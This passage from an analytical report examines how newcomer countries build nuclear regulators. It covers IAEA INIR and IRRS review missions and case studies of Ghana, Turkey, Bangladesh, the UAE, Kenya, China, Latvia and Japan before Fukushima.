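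| Phase 1 | Make an informed decision on nuclear power | Exist at least as a plan, with likely senior managers identified |
| Phase 2 | Invite bids or negotiate a contract | Have the staff, money and powers to license a site, assess a reactor design and inspect construction |
| Phase 3 | Operate the plant | Have licensed construction and operation, and be able to inspect a running reactor and enforce the rules |

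Phase 2 demands the most from the regulator. The government should set up the regulator early in the phase, and the regulator should then write any regulations that could affect the choice of reactor before anyone signs a contract. If the regulator asks for another safety system after the contract is signed, the plant has to be redesigned, and the government may well have to pay for the change. A regulator set up late will therefore be under pressure to accept whatever the government has already bought.

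The guide allows a new regulator at this stage to rely on consultants and on an experienced foreign regulator, which can be the seller country's, as long as it plans to need them less over time. The new regulator can also adopt another country's regulations if its staff understand them. By the time fuel arrives in Phase 3, it should be able to carry out its role in an emergency.

The regulator's independence is delicate because the guide also wants the regulator to take part in the group that coordinates the programme. Regulators could then feel responsible for keeping the project on schedule. But IAEA reviewers have also met regulators so anxious to be independent that they hardly talked to the future operator.

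The guide has less authority than the IAEA's safety standards. It presents its recommendations as expert opinion, not as a consensus of the member states. The IAEA acknowledges that in some countries the regulatory body has fallen behind the rest of the programme.

### How an INIR mission works

A government that wants an outside opinion can ask for an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review, or INIR mission. The IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, a 2021 account of the service's first ten years, describes the steps.

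The country first evaluates itself on all 19 issues, 8 to 12 months before the visit. IAEA staff read the result and may send people to help improve it. The main team usually has 8 to 11 members from the IAEA and other countries, who are expected to have at least 15 years' experience. They interview officials, agree on their conclusions and leave a draft report with recommendations and suggestions. A follow-up team returns 18 to 30 months later to check what the country has done, and makes no new recommendations.

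Much depends on the self-evaluation, but the IAEA found that some governments left out important ministries or made statements without evidence. Some cited laws throughout as proof that they were ready. A law may require the regulator to inspect construction, but the reviewers want to see the recruitment plan, the training programme and the regulations.

After the mission, the country turns the recommendations into a national action plan. The IAEA and the country then agree on an integrated work plan, normally for two or three years, which sets out what help the agency will give, when, and how it will be funded. A team of 15 to 20 IAEA staff supports each country that asks for one. Some of the training comes through the Technical Cooperation Programme. One of its projects paid for a safeguards course for newcomer countries in Beijing in September 2026, which the IAEA announced in *Interregional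 Training Course on Enhancing National Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026).

The agency also keeps a scorecard for each country, which Yasuraoka (2020) describes in *International Trends of Nuclear Power and IAEA Milestones Approach*, a set of IAEA training slides. On each issue, a country gets 0/3 if it has not started, 1/3 if it has a major gap, 2/3 if it has a smaller gap or an unfinished recommendation, and 3/3 if it has reached the milestone. The scorecard would be useful to a neighbouring country or a bank, but only the IAEA and the country concerned can see it.

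### What the missions find

The IAEA had carried out 30 missions in 21 countries by April 2020, counting follow-ups. The agency's web page on the service, *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, lists reports from eight more missions between 2021 and 2024. Since then, teams have visited Sri Lanka (IAEA, 2025), Viet Nam, El Salvador and Uzbekistan. That makes at least 42 missions to 26 countries by June 2026.

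The first 14 missions most often found an unfinished national policy, a weak regulatory framework, poor management of the preparations, gaps in nuclear law and no coordinated staffing plan. Later missions found much the same. Most countries in Phase 1 had not worked out what the preparations would cost, which makes it hard for a finance ministry to budget for a regulator.

The Phase 2 findings are more worrying, because these countries were supposed to be approaching a contract. Most had a law on radiation or nuclear energy but no comprehensive law fit for a power programme. Many still needed to ensure that the regulator was established, independent and properly staffed. Every Phase 2 mission found more work to do on human resources, including faster hiring at the regulator. The IAEA reports these findings with words such as "most" and "several" instead of numbers, so readers cannot tell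 from its account whether newcomers are improving. Some governments knew they had gaps and asked for a mission early to get help with a plan, so a long list of recommendations does not always mean that a country was careless.

### Ghana and Turkey

Ghana has followed the sequence fairly closely. It asked for a Phase 1 mission in December 2015, according to the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission, and a team that included experts from Germany, Morocco, South Africa and the United Kingdom arrived in January 2017. The team made twelve recommendations and eight suggestions. Ghana needed to finish the studies behind its decision, review whether its laws were adequate for nuclear power, and prepare for the next phase.

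When a senior IAEA official delivered the report, he noted that Ghana already had a comprehensive nuclear law and an independent regulator, which was reviewing old regulations and writing new ones. Neither was a result of the mission. Ghana had also run a research reactor since the 1990s, so it had some trained people to start with.

In 2018 the cabinet approved a company, Nuclear Power Ghana, to oversee the plant's construction and operation. A follow-up team came in October 2019 and judged that Ghana had completed eight of the twelve recommendations and six of the eight suggestions (IAEA, 2019). The studies were finished and the government had a plan for amending its laws, but funding, the fuel cycle, public involvement and the role of local industry still needed work. A more recent IAEA mission reviewed how Ghana had chosen its site, while the country was planning for both large and small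 reactors (World Nuclear News, *Ghana's site selection process for first nuclear plant assessed by IAEA*).

Turkey did things in a different order. In 2010 it signed an agreement under which Russia's state nuclear company would build, own and operate a plant at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast. At the time, the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. Turkey's Phase 2 INIR mission, meant to check whether a country is ready to negotiate a contract, did not take place until 2013. The government created a separate nuclear regulator only in July 2018, three months after construction of the first reactor began.

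Turkey had a regulator before 2018, the Authority, which had experience with research reactors and licensed the construction. But the guide warns against having one body both promote and regulate nuclear power. The mission's report is not on the IAEA's public list, so outsiders cannot easily compare the experts' recommendations with what Turkey did.

A Turkish official could reasonably reply that Turkey had a power plant under construction while Ghana was still studying sites. Ghana could be patient more easily because it had no signed deal to protect. The comparison shows that the IAEA will send a mission whether a government follows the sequence or reverses it.

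### Has a review ever delayed a reactor?

Governments decide whether to carry out an INIR mission's recommendations, and the IAEA's ten-year account names no case in which a mission held up a project. It lists politics, new forecasts of electricity demand, lack of finance, public opinion, and technical limits such as a weak grid as reasons programmes have stopped or slowed. The list does not include an unready regulator or a critical mission report.

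In several countries, the reviewers found the power plant project moving ahead without all the necessary laws and institutions. In the five follow-up missions up to 2020, the main reason countries had not carried out recommendations was that politicians had put off decisions about the programme. This suggests that delays to the project usually held up the preparations, and there is no example of poor preparation holding up the project.

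Uzbekistan's experience fits this. It decided on nuclear power in 2018, and an IAEA team spent 12 days there on a Phase 2 review in 2021 (Kun.uz, *IAEA experts give recommendations on construction of nuclear power plants in Uzbekistan*, 2021). The follow-up came in June 2026, about five years later instead of the usual 18 to 30 months. Builders poured the first concrete for a Russian-designed small reactor the same month, with Grossi at the ceremony, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The follow-up team found significant progress on laws, regulation, training and safety (World Nuclear News, *IAEA highlights Uzbekistan's nuclear infrastructure progress*). If it had found little progress, the finding would have come too late to affect the decision to start building.

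Viet Nam's case is harder to interpret. It hosted three missions between 2009 and 2014, cancelled its Ninh Thuan project in 2016 and revived it in 2024. It passed a new Atomic Energy Law in 2025, and another Phase 2 team arrived that December. The earlier missions may have made the government more aware in 2016 of how much work remained, but it decided to restart the project before it had the new law or the new review. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA reviews Viet Nam's nuclear power infrastructure development* quotes the IAEA's head of nuclear power, Aline des Cloizeaux, praising the steps Viet Nam had taken to "restart and accelerate" the project.

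INIR missions may have caused some delays that the public record doesn't show. A government that waited a year because of a mission's advice might prefer to blame the budget. Since 2017 the IAEA has published each report 90 days after delivering it, unless the country objects in writing, but its list includes only half of the 30 missions up to April 2020. Still, if the missions often changed timetables, the agency would have good reason to say so in a review of its own service. They probably do more to improve preparations that a government already wants to make than to delay its plans. The country's own regulator can legally stop a project by refusing a licence, so a government that sets up its regulator late also delays the one check that could stop construction.

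### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors produce less power than conventional power reactors, and manufacturers hope to build much of them in factories. They appeal to newcomers partly because they can run on smaller grids. The IAEA recommends that no single unit exceed about 10% of a grid's capacity, so that the grid can survive a sudden shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of about 10,000 megawatts, which many poorer countries do not have, while a 50-megawatt reactor would need only about 500.

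The 2024 edition was the first to include an annex on small modular reactors, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA’s updated Milestones for nuclear-curious nations include a focus on SMRs* (2024). All 19 issues still apply to these reactors, though some are easier to address. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, so the emergency zone around it may be smaller and more sites may be suitable. It also needs less money upfront, and in some countries private investors have started the discussions about nuclear power.

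The operator of a small reactor may need fewer people than the operator of a large plant, but the IAEA expects the regulator to need about as many, with the same range of skills. A country that buys one small reactor could therefore pay nearly the full cost of a nuclear regulator for a fraction of the electricity. The regulator also has to be ready sooner, because construction should be quicker. Recognising the licensing decisions of a country that has already approved the design would save some work, but the new regulator's staff would still have to understand why the design is safe and inspect the construction.

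The IAEA has started to adapt its help. Its *Supporting Member States' Capacities on Small Modular Reactors, their Technologies and Applications* sets out a four-year technical cooperation project that began in January 2026. It is unclear whether the project can train regulators as quickly as companies can sell reactors. Uzbekistan is already building a reactor, and Ghana may follow.

### Could lenders insist on readiness?

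Development banks could give the Milestones Approach some of the force it lacks. In June 2025 the World Bank ended its decades-old policy of not financing nuclear power, and later that month its president, Ajay Banga, signed a partnership agreement with Grossi. The IAEA is to help the bank's staff learn about nuclear safety, security, safeguards and waste. The bank's initial interests were extending the lives of existing reactors and preparing the way for small modular ones, which matter more to newcomers.

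Most of the spending on a plant comes in Phase 3, after the country should have a working regulator, so a lender has leverage at the right moment. It could refuse to pay for construction until a Phase 2 mission had taken place, the government had published the mission's report, and a follow-up team had confirmed that the main gaps were closed. The IAEA already suggests that suppliers and other outside organisations use its guide to judge a country's progress.

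Using INIR missions as a test for loans could make them less useful, though. They depend on governments describing their own weaknesses, and a ministry with a billion-dollar loan at stake would have good reason not to disclose that its regulator has no engineers. The reviewers also only give advice, and don't rule on whether a country is fit to build. A bank might do better to leave the missions as they are and check a few facts itself: whether parliament has passed the nuclear law, whether the regulator has its own budget, and how many qualified people it employs. It could then release the money in stages, as the regulator issues its licences.

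In 2000 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set this kind of condition when it approved a loan to help Ukraine, which already had nuclear power, complete two reactors. The terms included independence for the national nuclear regulator. Ukraine turned the loan down, objecting mainly to other terms such as higher electricity prices, and finished the reactors without it.

Newcomers may be able to avoid a lender's safety condition more easily than Ukraine could. Some choose a supplier early through an agreement between governments, and the IAEA lists loans or investment from the seller's side among the usual contents of such agreements. If the World Bank insists on a working regulator and the seller's government does not, a country in a hurry may take the seller's money. The condition would work best on countries that want a choice of suppliers or cannot get a good offer from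 one, and those may not be the countries most likely to build before they are ready.

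## Regulators trained by the country that sells the reactor

Besides any loan, the seller's government often offers to train the buyer's regulator, review licence documents with it and send people to help inspect the site. The reasons are largely practical. Outside the company that makes a reactor, the people who know the design best are usually the regulators who licensed it at home, and there is a lot of paperwork to review. The application for commissioning tests on one Turkish reactor ran to more than 22,000 pages, according to World Nuclear News' *Permission granted for commissioning work on Akkuyu 2*.

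Neither a seller that has promised a start-up date nor a government that needs the electricity wants to wait while a new regulator learns the design from scratch. Turkey's 2010 agreement with Russia, for example, required the first reactor at Akkuyu to enter service within seven years of receiving all its construction permits, according to World Nuclear News' *Turkey and Russia discuss state of nuclear projects*.

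### Bangladesh

Bangladesh agreed in November 2011 to buy two Russian reactors for a site at Rooppur. Three months later its science ministry signed an agreement with Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, on licensing, nuclear law and training. Bangladesh did not have a separate regulator of its own until February 2013, when it set up the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA).

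The regulator's main support contract, signed in November 2016, runs for 11 years, according to the *Bangladesh National Report to the 8th and 9th Review Meeting* (2022) by the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA). The contract is with VO Safety, a technical support organisation whose specialists do analysis and inspection work for Rostechnadzor. The two sides had agreed that the help would cover reviews of licence documents, joint inspections at the site and in the factories, new regulations, and training. BAERA licensed construction of the first reactor less than a year after the contract was signed, and builders poured the first concrete four weeks later.

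Bangladesh also benefited from a reference plant, an existing plant of the same design whose documents show how another regulator judged the design. Rooppur's is Novovoronezh II in Russia. When the government chose a reactor, BAERA required only a proven design with a reference plant. *Strong Ties*, a newsletter article from Rosatom, the Russian state company building Rooppur, describes how BAERA's inspectors later trained at Novovoronezh.

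Foreign regulators reviewed BAERA for the IAEA in late 2022, and the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Bangladesh* (2022) describes how BAERA handled submissions. Its staff first checked that a submission was complete, and sometimes asked Bangladeshi universities for an opinion. They then sent it to VO Safety, a Russian organization, for review, and BAERA made the decision. BAERA had not issued any binding regulations since its founding act. It relied on rules from 1997 that allowed it to fill gaps with IAEA standards and the seller's rules, so many of the rules for judging the reactor came from Russia, which also supplied it.

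In August 2022, BAERA had 128 staff, 68 of them technical, and it had recruited about 46 technical staff in the previous two years. Thirteen inspectors covered the power plant. Of the six inspectors BAERA hired in 2015, only one remained, as the resident inspector at Rooppur. The rest of the team that the reviewers watched had between seven months and two and a half years of experience, and lacked expertise in welding and metallurgy. VO Safety had seven representatives at the site.

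The reviewers asked how BAERA judged the advice it was paying for. Officials showed them examples but had no written procedure. The IAEA team concluded that BAERA needed enough knowledge to understand what VO Safety told it and to make its own decisions.

The power plant also drew attention away from BAERA's other work, which includes regulating more than 4,800 facilities that use radiation. Training concentrated on Rooppur, and several experienced inspectors had moved from radiation facilities to the nuclear safety division. Fourteen technical staff, half of them recent recruits, handled hospitals, industry and other users of radiation. This is not Russia's fault, since nobody would expect a reactor seller to train inspectors of cobalt machines. But a country that relies on the seller for regulatory help may end up with a regulator trained and staffed mainly to oversee the reactor.

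### What BAERA stopped or changed

BAERA did change the project. While reviewing the site, its staff saw that the river could shift during the plant's lifetime and called for a barrier. When the builders proposed strengthening the soil under the reactors, BAERA consulted Bangladeshi and foreign experts, then required core samples, further analysis and long-term monitoring. It also issued several enforcement notices after 2016, and the plant's owner appealed none of them.

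BAERA's most public refusal came in April 2026, when it withheld the licence to load the first fuel at Rooppur. The science ministry had set the loading for 7 April after Rosatom gave it the timetable, and the leaders of both countries were due to open the event by video. Officials blamed unfinished work on fire safety, among other issues, according to The Financial Express' *Fuel loading into Rooppur N power plant stalls again*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ministry's top official told reporters loading "depends entirely" on the regulator's clearance.

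BAERA issued the licence on 16 April (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear fuel loading completed at Rooppur 1*), and the reactor first supplied electricity to the grid that November (World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy*, 2026). The nine-day delay was very short for a project already more than three years late, but BAERA accepted it when signing the licence in time for the ceremony would have been easier.

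The Russian advisers may have helped BAERA to hold out. BAERA and VO Safety made 257 observations during a joint inspection the previous November, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Fuel Loading at Rooppur Nuclear Plant Delayed Over Fire Safety Licensing Issues* (2026). Many may have been minor, but VO Safety evidently did not simply let the plant pass.

The known disputes concerned the river, the soil and fire protection. Bangladeshi engineers know more about their rivers than a Russian designer does, and a fire service can judge fire protection without having licensed a reactor. The IAEA report gives no example of BAERA getting the reactor itself changed. The design may not have needed changing, but if it did, BAERA would probably have depended on VO Safety to notice.

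### Turkey and the United Arab Emirates

At Akkuyu, Turkey is getting the same type of reactor from a seller with an even larger stake, because Rosatom also owns the plant. The Turkish Atomic Energy Authority, then the regulator, hired a Czech nuclear research institute, ÚJV Řež. With Russian advisers, one arm of the Russian state would have been checking another's plant. The Czechs were to write a licensing method based on Turkish, Russian and international documents, use it to check the investor's safety documents, and train the authority's staff in it, according to Technický týdeník's *Čeští experti pomohou s realizací tureckého jaderného programu*.

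The choice makes sense because the Czech Republic has decades of experience with earlier reactors of the same family. But an independent adviser cannot stop parliament from changing the laws a regulator works under. In 2016 Turkey amended three laws, and Rosatom's *The institutions of continuing professional education of the nuclear industry of Russia* says the changes "significantly simplify licensing procedures". They may only have removed pointless paperwork, but Rosatom's praise is weak evidence of that because it was the company applying for the licences.

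The United Arab Emirates set up its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, in September 2009, three months before it chose a South Korean consortium to build four reactors at Barakah. The regulator's first director general, William Travers, had been the most senior staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The regulator recruited other experienced foreigners and hired outside consultants to help review the design. It also cooperated with South Korea's regulator and drew on the Korean review of the reference plant, Shin-Kori 3 and 4. Unlike Bangladesh's regulator, it employed people who had reviewed reactors before and could tell when a Korean conclusion needed further review.

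The first Barakah reactor was due to start in 2017, but the regulator did not license its operation until February 2020. The owners said they needed time for outside safety assessments and for improving their operators' skills. It is hard to tell whether the regulator insisted on the delay or the owners themselves saw that they were not ready. OGN News reports that all four reactors are now in commercial operation.

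| | Bangladesh | Turkey | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the seller | November 2011 | May 2010 | December 2009 |
| Separate regulator | February 2013 | July 2018 | September 2009 |
| First construction licence | November 2017 | April 2018 | July 2012 |
| Seller's financial stake | Russian loan for 90% of the cost | Russian ownership of the plant | Building contract, later an 18% share |
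| Regulator's outside help | Mainly Russia's VO Safety, also India's regulator | ÚJV Řež | Experienced foreign staff, consultants, South Korea's regulator |

The Emirati regulator was in the best position to say no, but few newcomers could afford to recruit a staff of experienced foreigners as it did. Turkey's approach of hiring one foreign institute is probably more useful to a poorer country because it costs far less.

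### Help that does not come with a reactor

Some governments pay to help a country's nuclear regulator without selling that country a reactor. The European Union began funding nuclear safety in the former Soviet Union in 1991, and in 2007 it opened its programme to the rest of the world, with €524 million for the years to 2013. Vrijen, Kelly and Leroy (2011), in *Evaluation of the implementation of the Council Regulation (EURATOM) No 300/2007*, count €193.5 million for 50 projects from 2007 to 2009, of which €26.5 million, or 14%, went to strengthening regulators. Safer operation of existing plants and nuclear waste handling each got about three times as much. The regulators' share rose to 21% in 2010.

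The programme can pay for work that no reactor seller has a reason to fund. In Mongolia, which has no nuclear power plant, a 32-month project costing €1.1 million drafted regulations, trained regulatory staff and produced a plan for managing a damaged irradiator (PreventionWeb's *EU and Mongolia complete nuclear safety project*). In a project that ended in 2025, French public bodies helped Iraq's regulator improve its rules and licensing for radioactive waste sites and trained its laboratory staff to check liquid releases (Expertise France's *Iraq enhances Radioactive Waste Management capabilities*, 2025).

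European help can also be very slow. The EU approved six projects for Ukraine's regulator between 2007 and 2009, but all six were still in procurement in March 2011. Ukraine could wait because it already had a regulator, but a newcomer with a date set for pouring its first concrete could not. The seller's help has a real advantage here, since VO Safety had people living near the Rooppur site.

A country can take both kinds of help. The EU planned projects to help Belarus set up licensing, inspection and enforcement as it prepared for its first nuclear power plant, which Russia went on to build. The EU also prepared eleven projects in Russia, some of them for the Russian regulator, but cancelled them when the two sides failed to conclude the financing agreements. Vrijen and colleagues regretted this, partly because Russia exports so much nuclear technology. Bangladesh, for example, would have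 gained from any improvement in the organisation advising it.

The United States has offered regulatory assistance since the early 1990s, when its Nuclear Regulatory Commission began training regulators in countries with Soviet-designed reactors. The commission now also works with countries new to nuclear power. American and European help is more independent than a support contract tied to a single sale, but it isn't entirely disinterested, because American and French companies also sell reactors. A regulator trained in American methods may well find an American design easier to license.

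### How much does the conflict of interest matter?

At Rooppur, the Russian government owns the builder, lends 90% of the $12.65 billion cost, and controls the regulator whose support organisation advises Bangladesh's own regulator, BAERA. BAERA belongs to the same ministry responsible for building the plant. The IAEA team warned that this could compromise BAERA's decisions.

The Russian connection can cause problems even if everyone acts in good faith. Rostechnadzor had already licensed the reference plant, so a VO Safety engineer who found a basic flaw in Rooppur's design would also be telling colleagues that they had missed it in Russia. The selling country's own oversight can also fail. In 2013 South Korea discovered that suppliers had faked test results for safety cables, including some installed at Shin-Kori 3 and 4, the reference plant for Barakah.

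To avoid conflicts of interest, BAERA took contracted advice on the plant only from the Russian regulator, that regulator's support organisation, and the regulators of other countries. This excluded consultants who might also work for the builder, but still allowed advice from the seller's government. Under IAEA standards, a regulator with no alternative may use an adviser with a conflicting interest, provided it monitors the arrangement and assesses the advice carefully. The reviewers recommended formal rules on conflicts of interest among outside experts and praised VO Safety's on-the-job training at the site.

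Buyers of Russian reactors have found expertise outside Russia. Turkey found Czech experts, and Bangladesh signed an agreement in April 2017 with India's regulator, which oversees Russian-built reactors at Kudankulam. These cases weaken the argument, made by defenders of the arrangement, that nobody outside the selling country knows the design well enough. The argument will be much stronger for a new small modular reactor that only the seller's regulator has ever licensed.

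IAEA reviews also provide a second opinion. In August 2025 the agency sent a team to Rooppur with 14 experts from eight countries, including Bulgaria, Finland and Hungary, which have long run reactors of the same family. Russia had only an observer. The team recommended fire safety improvements eight months before BAERA held back the licence over fire safety (International Fire and Safety Journal's *IAEA experts assess safety at Rooppur nuclear power plant in Bangladesh*). An outside finding like this probably makes it easier for a young regulator to refuse a minister.

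But the team mostly examined how the staff would run the plant. An earlier IAEA review had looked at the conceptual design. The Daily Star's *UN agency asks Rooppur to improve safety before opening* points out that the IAEA does not "approve" plants. Neither review could replace engineers who follow the project for years and read the documents as they arrive.

A buyer could have the seller's regulator explain the design and pay someone from a third country to check the most important conclusions. The extra expense would be tiny for a plant that costs $12.65 billion. Bangladesh may need such an adviser soon. Its contract with VO Safety ends in November 2027, about when both reactors are due to be finished, but the plant is designed to run for 60 years.

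## Peer review of national regulators

The foreign regulators who asked BAERA how it judged its Russian advice were on an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, in which senior regulators from several countries check a national regulator against the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA started the service in 2006 by combining several older ones, and France hosted the first full review that year. IRRS reviewers interview officials and watch inspectors at work in the country, while parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety question one another based on written reports. An IRRS team looks mainly at how the regulator does its job now, whereas an INIR team checks whether a country is ready for its first power plant.

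### From invitation to follow-up

A mission starts with a formal request from the government, sometimes at the IAEA's suggestion. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013, updated in 2018) describe the steps that follow. Six to nine months before the visit, the team leader, a senior regulator from another country, meets the host to agree on what the team will review.

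The host also assesses itself by answering questions in SARIS, an IAEA software tool. The questions cover each part of the regulator's work and are linked to the safety standards. The main standard has 36 requirements, such as a national safety policy and a regulator free from undue influence. Answering the questions can take nine months or more. The host then writes an action plan for the gaps it finds and sends everything to the reviewers at least two months before they arrive.

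The IAEA chooses the reviewers in consultation with the host country. They usually spend ten days to two weeks there, checking the self-assessment by interviewing staff, reading documents and going along on inspections. They sort their findings into three types. A recommendation means the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement. A suggestion is an improvement that isn't strictly required, and a good practice is something other countries could copy.

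The host gets the final report two or three months later. If the government has not published it within 90 days, the IAEA publishes it unless the government asks it not to. Lithuania published its 2026 report less than two months after the reviewers left, according to a notice from its nuclear regulator, VATESI (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026). A follow-up team should check progress within four years, but the government has to invite that team too.

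The IAEA's regular budget pays at least part of the cost, through the safety and security programme. The guidelines leave funding details to the preparatory meeting. The host's biggest expense is probably the staff time spent on the self-assessment, which is a serious burden for a regulator with a handful of people.

Most governments can put off a peer review for as long as they like. The exception is European Union members, which must have one every ten years under the EU's nuclear safety directive, according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*.

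### Kenya's two reviews

Kenya asked the IAEA for a peer review mission in November 2014. It sent its self-assessment at the end of May 2016, and nine regulators from eight countries, including India, Spain and Zimbabwe, arrived in Nairobi in July. They spent ten days with the Radiation Protection Board, which regulated radiation in hospitals and industry, and visited the Kenyatta National Hospital with the Board's inspectors.

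The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Republic of Kenya* (2016) concluded that Kenya's regulatory board was not effectively independent. The health minister appointed the board's members and chief officer, signed the inspectors' certificates and made the regulations. The board's funding came through the health ministry, which also used and promoted radiation in medicine. Some board members held authorisations issued by the board itself. An inspector who wanted to close a treatment room in a public hospital could therefore have had to justify the closure to a superior responsible for keeping the room open.

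Kenya also had no national safety policy and only two sets of regulations, from 1986 and 2010. The law did not cover the transport of radioactive material or the safe management of radioactive waste. The board collected orphan sources and kept them in a bunker on its premises, but there was no formal system for dealing with them.

The board had already found some of these gaps in its self-assessment. Part of what the foreign reviewers added must have been public criticism of the ministry's control of the board, which the board's own staff could hardly make. The IAEA (2016) put the need for independence in the headline of its press release. The message soon became weaker in Kenya, where Business Daily ran the much more cheerful headline *United Nations agency says Kenya on track*. In the same article, Arthur Koteng, a senior official at the board, insisted that the board already made its decisions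 independently.

In 2019 Kenya passed a new Nuclear Regulatory Act, and the Kenya Nuclear Regulatory Authority has since taken over from the board. The review may have helped, but the government was already drafting a bill when the team arrived in 2016. A second team, made up of 11 regulators and two IAEA staff, came in October 2025. The table compares the main findings from 2016 with those of the second team, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International and in World Nuclear News' *Kenya shows strong commitment to nuclear and radiation safety* (2025).

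| Subject | July 2016 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National safety policy | None; team recommended one | Team recommended one again |
| Independence | Regulator under the health ministry; team recommended separation | New regulator; team encouraged the government to support its independence |
| Regulations | Two sets, with large gaps | 14 in draft |
| Management system (how the regulator plans and checks its own work) | Team recommended one | Team recommended one again |
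| Inspection | Praise for training inspectors in prosecution | Praise for inspection campaigns; team asked for enough resources to regulate all users |

Kenya made progress with its law and its inspections. But more than nine years passed before the 2025 mission, and neither account of that mission mentions an earlier follow-up. Jamaica approved its regulations four years after its act took effect, whereas Kenya's 14 regulations were still drafts after six years. The delay matters more now because Kenya is preparing to build a research reactor and is considering nuclear power.

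The government, not the regulator, is responsible for the missing safety policy and for the regulator's independence. IRRS reviewers spend most of their time with the regulator, so the people who listen to them most closely may not be able to carry out their most important recommendations. (The management system is the regulator's own job, though, and Kenya's two regulators have had nine years to work on it.)

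### China's growing workload

China's review in July 2025 was much larger. A team of 24, led by Britain's former chief nuclear inspector, Mark Foy, spent 12 days examining everything from power plants to medical radiation. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, part of the environment ministry, hosted the team. Foy called the agency a "strong, competent and trusted" regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*.

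The team's main worry was staffing. China had 32 operating reactors when a follow-up team visited in 2016. By the 2025 mission it had 59, with another 32 under construction and 21 planned. Foy said the regulator would have to recruit and train many people in the coming years. The reviewers also asked for a documented way of planning inspections, a programme for overseeing safety culture (roughly, whether people at a plant put safety first in practice) and clearer plans for protecting people in an emergency.

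The regulator probably knew about its staffing problem already, since the shortage was one of two policy subjects it discussed with the team. But it can now quote foreign experts when it asks for more posts. The reviewers could not easily tell it how many to ask for, because IAEA standards require adequate staff but do not set a number of inspectors per reactor. The government said it planned to publish the report, but it said only that it would consider inviting a follow-up team.

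### Counting missions and findings

The IAEA numbers its mission reports within each year. Kenya's July 2016 report is the fifth for that year, and Latvia's October 2024 report is the fourth. This suggests about five to ten missions a year, or very roughly 100 to 200 since 2006, including follow-ups. The numbers don't indicate what share of first missions led to a follow-up.

Latvia resolved most of the findings from its 2019 review within five years. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the Republic of Latvia* (2024) lists 23 recommendations and 12 suggestions from that review. The follow-up team closed 17 of the recommendations (74%) and 10 of the suggestions (83%). The team was fairly strict, and refused to close a finding just because Latvia had a plan to deal with it. Much of the unfinished work concerned radioactive waste and emergencies.

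Latvia's results are weak evidence about the average country, because governments that have done nothing since their first review are less likely to invite a second. Closing a recommendation also doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. The team praised Latvia for achievements including revised laws, a staffing plan and a training plan. These should lead to better inspections, but the team could more easily confirm that the plans existed than measure their effect on a hospital.

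IRRS reports warn that the number of findings is "in no way a measure" of a country's status and should not be compared between countries. For example, one recommendation in Kenya's report was that the government revise its legal framework to include all the relevant provisions of an IAEA standard, which lists 19. Another team might have made several recommendations from the same gaps. Reviews also vary in scope, with some covering everything from dentists to reactors and others only power plants.

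The warning is convincing for small differences, but less so for very large ones. Lithuania received 5 recommendations in 2026, while Kenya received at least 28 in 2016. Lithuania's reviewers found no significant failure to meet the standards, and Kenya's found that much of the legal framework was missing. A donor could reasonably conclude that Kenya needed more help, but should base that conclusion on the findings rather than the number of recommendations.

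### Japan before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant and knocked out the power needed to cool its reactors, three of which melted down. Less than four years earlier, an IRRS team had reviewed the responsible regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). If peer review can identify and strengthen a weak regulator, it should have done so with NISA.

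Japan set up NISA inside its energy agency, which was part of the economy ministry, as the IAEA explains in *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*. Both the agency and the ministry promoted nuclear power.

The 2007 team knew about this arrangement. Its ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator, spent six days in Japan. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the team called NISA "effectively independent" from the energy agency. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion, and suggested only that the law could make NISA's independence clearer.

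Nine years later, the team reviewing Kenya's regulator found it in a similar position, inside a ministry with conflicting duties, and reached the opposite conclusion. There are good reasons for the difference. Some Kenyan board members held authorisations from their own board, and Fukushima had probably made reviewers more suspicious. But Japan had one of the world's largest nuclear industries, and senior regulators who met their Japanese colleagues regularly may have been inclined to be polite. The public record doesn't show how much this affected their conclusion.

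The team also thought that NISA tended to overrule the companies instead of listening to them, and advised it to build more trust. This looks odd now, but the team may have been partly right. A regulator can be bossy about paperwork and still give way on expensive safety measures, and a short visit is much more likely to reveal the bossiness.

The reviewers' finding most relevant to the later disaster was that Japan had no legal rules for severe accidents, meaning those worse than its plants were designed to withstand, because it considered the plants safe enough already. Companies took precautions voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach, but did not include the subject among the five priorities in its summary.

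In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the IAEA later concluded that the operator, the regulator and the public had all assumed that the plants' design would protect them. NISA had objected to a proposal for special emergency zones near plants, arguing that a large release of radioactive material was extremely unlikely. So the 2007 team had noticed a result of this assumption without seriously challenging the assumption itself.

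Other findings were more critical. The reviewers wrote that the responsibilities of Japan's nuclear bodies seemed "intertwined", and recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and a separate safety commission. They worried that staff changed jobs every two or three years. They noted that accidents at foreign plants had usually not led to changes in Japan, and recommended that NISA make the companies learn from them.

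### The case for the reviewers

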